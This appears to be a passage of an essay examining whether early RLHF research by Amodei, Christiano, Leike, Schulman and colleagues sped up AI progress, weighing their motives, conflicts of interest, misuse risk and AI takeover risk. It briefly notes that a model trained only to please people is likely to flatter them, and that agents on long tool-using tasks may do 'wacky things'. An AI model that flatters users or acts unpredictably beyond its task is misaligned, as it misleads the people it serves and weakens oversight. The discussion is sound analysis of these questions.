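In a conversation with Anthropic's other founders, he said that the whole reason for scaling up the models was that the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". A small language model cannot write a summary worth judging, so it learns little from people's ratings. Researchers who want to study human feedback on difficult tasks therefore need a more capable model, and when they succeed, that model also becomes more useful. On this account, the safety research required the capabilities research.

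His colleague Chris Olah gave another reason, which was that a safety team Amodei had started did some of the scaling work because its members thought forecasting AI would help people take them, and safety, seriously. The forecasts had limits, however. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model's average error as it learns to predict text is remarkably predictable, but that specific abilities, such as arithmetic or programming, are very hard to predict and sometimes appear abruptly. The forecasts are therefore less useful to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability.

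Amodei offered this history as an explanation, and it works as a defence of his motives, but it undermines Christiano's distinction. If safety-minded people trained larger language models in order to use RLHF, the stronger argument for harm overlaps with the argument about RLHF. A critic could blame the plan to develop RLHF for some of the excitement about GPT-3, long before ChatGPT.

It also qualifies Christiano's reply that GPT did not begin as an alignment strategy. His reply remains true of the transformer and Radford's first GPT, but seems less true of the larger versions.

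"The whole reason" is surely too strong. Many OpenAI employees had other motives, and Microsoft did not invest $1 billion in 2019 to support research on human feedback. Other companies also had reasons to try larger models. If RLHF was one reason among several, the originators share the credit and blame for GPT-3 with many others. Still, Christiano's estimate of a few days does not include the work Amodei and his team did on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

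Amodei also broke with OpenAI as an institution. Fortune (2023) reports that he quit because he wanted to build "a more trusted model", and in 2021 he founded Anthropic, which then competed with OpenAI. He still thinks the danger is serious. According to Transformer, he has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and has written that problems seem especially likely when AI goes from being less powerful than people to more powerful. His estimate covers AI as a whole, and he did not say how much of the risk came from his own work.

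### Schulman, Irving, Lowe and Hilton

While still at OpenAI, Schulman defended RLHF's safety more directly than the others. He told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that training with RLHF "does feel very safe", because the model is only trying to write something that pleases a person and has no concern about anything else in the world. This is a fair reason not to expect a chatbot to seize power, but it gives little reason to trust what the chatbot says, because a model trained only to please people is likely to flatter them.

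Schulman limited the claim, saying that a model that carries out long tasks with tools might have a reason to do "wacky things" along the way, and that current methods might not be sufficient where the stakes were higher. Companies have since trained models for such tasks. In 2026 Schulman signed the same letter as Leike.

Christiano, Leike, Schulman, Ryan Lowe and Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, all helped write the 2022 InstructGPT paper. Published before ChatGPT was released, it warned that models which follow instructions better are also easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation. It added that the team had aligned the models with the preferences of particular labellers, researchers and customers, and did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

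In June 2024 Hilton and Daniel Ziegler, lead author of the 2019 paper on GPT-2, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked them to let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Irving became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and kept working on debate, the method he had wanted RLHF to lead to. None of this shows whether Irving, Lowe or Hilton now thinks the early research was worth its costs, so it isn't evidence that any of them has changed position.

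### What the defenders had at stake

Everyone quoted here is judging work that made his reputation, and most had other interests as well. When Christiano spoke to Patel, he was a member of the trust that will eventually choose most of Anthropic's board. He said he had tried to get rid of most investments that might conflict with that role or his policy work, but he still owned shares in the chipmakers TSMC and Nvidia. He had also been betting against Nvidia since about 2016, which had gone very badly. His nonprofit tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei runs Anthropic, Leike works there, and Schulman helped to found OpenAI.

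*Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. One interviewee, Filan, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong. Another thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had drawn the attention of the public and policymakers.

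Three of the experts complained that safety researchers were too close to these companies. Staff may want their employer to win the race, and their contracts can restrict what they say about the company, in some cases for life. The experts were not a representative sample, and none came from Yudkowsky's institute, whose staff would probably have been harsher.

A conflict of interest gives readers a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Christiano's admission that he misjudged how large a model would be needed for debate is more believable because it hurts his case. His estimate that he sped up AI by a few days helps his case, but outsiders can test it against investment figures and release dates, as Habryka tried to do. Leike's account of how OpenAI treated his team and Amodei's account of why OpenAI built GPT-3 are much harder to check because most of the evidence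 is private.

### Which concessions could overturn the defence?

The defenders admit drawbacks related to the speed of AI progress, the limits of the method, and the behaviour of the institutions that use it. Misuse is a risk in all three areas, because a better method for controlling AI helps whoever has the AI.

Christiano could accept Habryka's figure of 16 weeks and still defend the research if he thought its benefits were large enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that bringing dangerous AI forward by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Four weeks would then add about 0.8 points, and 16 weeks about 3.1. RLHF would have to reduce the danger by more than that to be worthwhile. The research would be much harder to defend if a critic also counted GPT-3, as Amodei's account gives them reason to, because the speed-up might then be many months.

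The limits of the method could weaken the defence more. The defence still holds if plain RLHF fails, because Leike and Christiano always meant to replace it. But if every method that builds on it fails too, RLHF does almost nothing to reduce the danger from such systems, and even a speed-up of a few days is too much. Leike's poor results on fuzzy tasks do not prove that this will happen, but they concern the part of the plan that the defence most depends on.

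The institutional costs that the defenders admit depend on what companies do next. Even if scalable oversight works, companies that treat safety as Leike says OpenAI did might not pay for it, in which case the early research would have led to a solution nobody used. Governments could still require it, which may be why many of the originators now ask for outside pressure. Christiano was already asking for it in 2023. Leike and Schulman joined in when they signed the 2026 letter, which, as Clark reproduces it, says that society "may need the option to buy time".

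Misuse is the hardest of the admitted costs to limit, because the better RLHF works, the more it helps dictators as well as careful companies. Christiano answers that AI takeover is the greater danger, and the defence depends on that judgement even if his research sped up AI development by only a few days.
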